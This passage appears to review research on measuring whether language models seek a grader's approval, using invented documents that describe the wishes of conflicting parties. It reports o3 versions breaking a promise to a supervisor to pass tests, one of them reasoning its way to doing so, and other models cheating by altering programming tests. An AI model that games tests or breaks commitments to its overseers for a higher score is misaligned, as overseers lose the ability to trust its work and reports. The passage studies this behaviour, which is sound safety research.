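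The researchers had first tried documents about only one party's wishes, but the models inferred everyone else's from them. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read that European law required a certain style. It concluded that the leadership must support the law, so it adopted the style. Describing two parties with opposite wishes prevents this, because the model cannot please both.

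To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three models to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model was trying to please. On three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers blame this model's training, since the model they started from already favoured the grader. That is plausible, and the results did move towards users after the training, but it means the check was not completely successful.

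They then tested four versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. Later versions sided with the grader more, on average across 14 sets of coding tasks. Their choices changed comparatively little in conflicts that did not involve the grader, such as those between users and OpenAI's leadership, so the models had not simply become more responsive to everyone's wishes.

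In another experiment, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could complete its task only by using it. A late version of o3 broke the promise 87% of the time if the documents said that the grader rewarded completing tasks and the leadership wanted honesty. If the documents said the reverse, it broke the promise only 9% of the time. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late version already broke its promise at a rate close to 87% before it read any documents. The main effect of the documents was therefore to make it keep its promise when they said that the grader rewarded honesty, even though they also said that the leadership cared more about finishing the task.

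The method also gave sensible results for models that other researchers had trained. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had rewarded two models for passing programming tests, and both had learned to cheat by altering the tests. The average difference in favour of the grader was 86 points for one model, compared with 33 without this training, and 15 points for the other, compared with 2.

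These experiments come closer than the others to testing the strong form of the teleological premise, because the researchers changed what the model believed would earn approval and checked whether its behaviour changed to match. But the conclusion depends on the model having acquired the intended beliefs and no others. Smith and colleagues warn that training on invented documents sometimes fails to implant a belief, especially an implausible one. Højmark and colleagues found that models did not always recall the information during complicated tasks, so a small difference in behaviour might only reflect a failure of recall. Documents about the grader might also have been more convincing than those about users. That could exaggerate the grader's influence on any one version of o3, but it does not easily explain why this influence grew during training.

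The method also cannot show whether a model wants the grader's approval for its own sake. Like Miriam, who values vaccination only because it protects her from flu, a model might seek approval as a means to something else, such as avoiding further changes to itself. Højmark and colleagues deliberately count both as reward-seeking. The difference would matter if the grader lost its power over the model, because only a model that valued approval for its own sake would have a reason to keep seeking it.

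A simple habit, such as using one style of code or breaking promises, cannot explain the results, because both copies of o3 would then have behaved in the same way. A more general tendency to do whatever the model associates with a grader's approval could explain them. The documents said which behaviour the grader rewarded, so the model did not have to work out how to get a high score, but it sometimes seems to have done so anyway. In one case, a late version of o3 reasoned that if it kept its promise, the tests would fail and the grader would then fail it, and it then broke the promise. The researchers chose this example because it was striking, so it does not show how common such reasoning is.

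A stricter experiment could use documents that explain how a grader works without saying which behaviour it rewards. The model would have to infer which action would score well. If it did so in many unfamiliar tasks, and adapted whenever the documents described a different grader, its behaviour would be directed at a high score and not tied to particular cues. That would be enough to treat a high score as its goal when predicting its behaviour.
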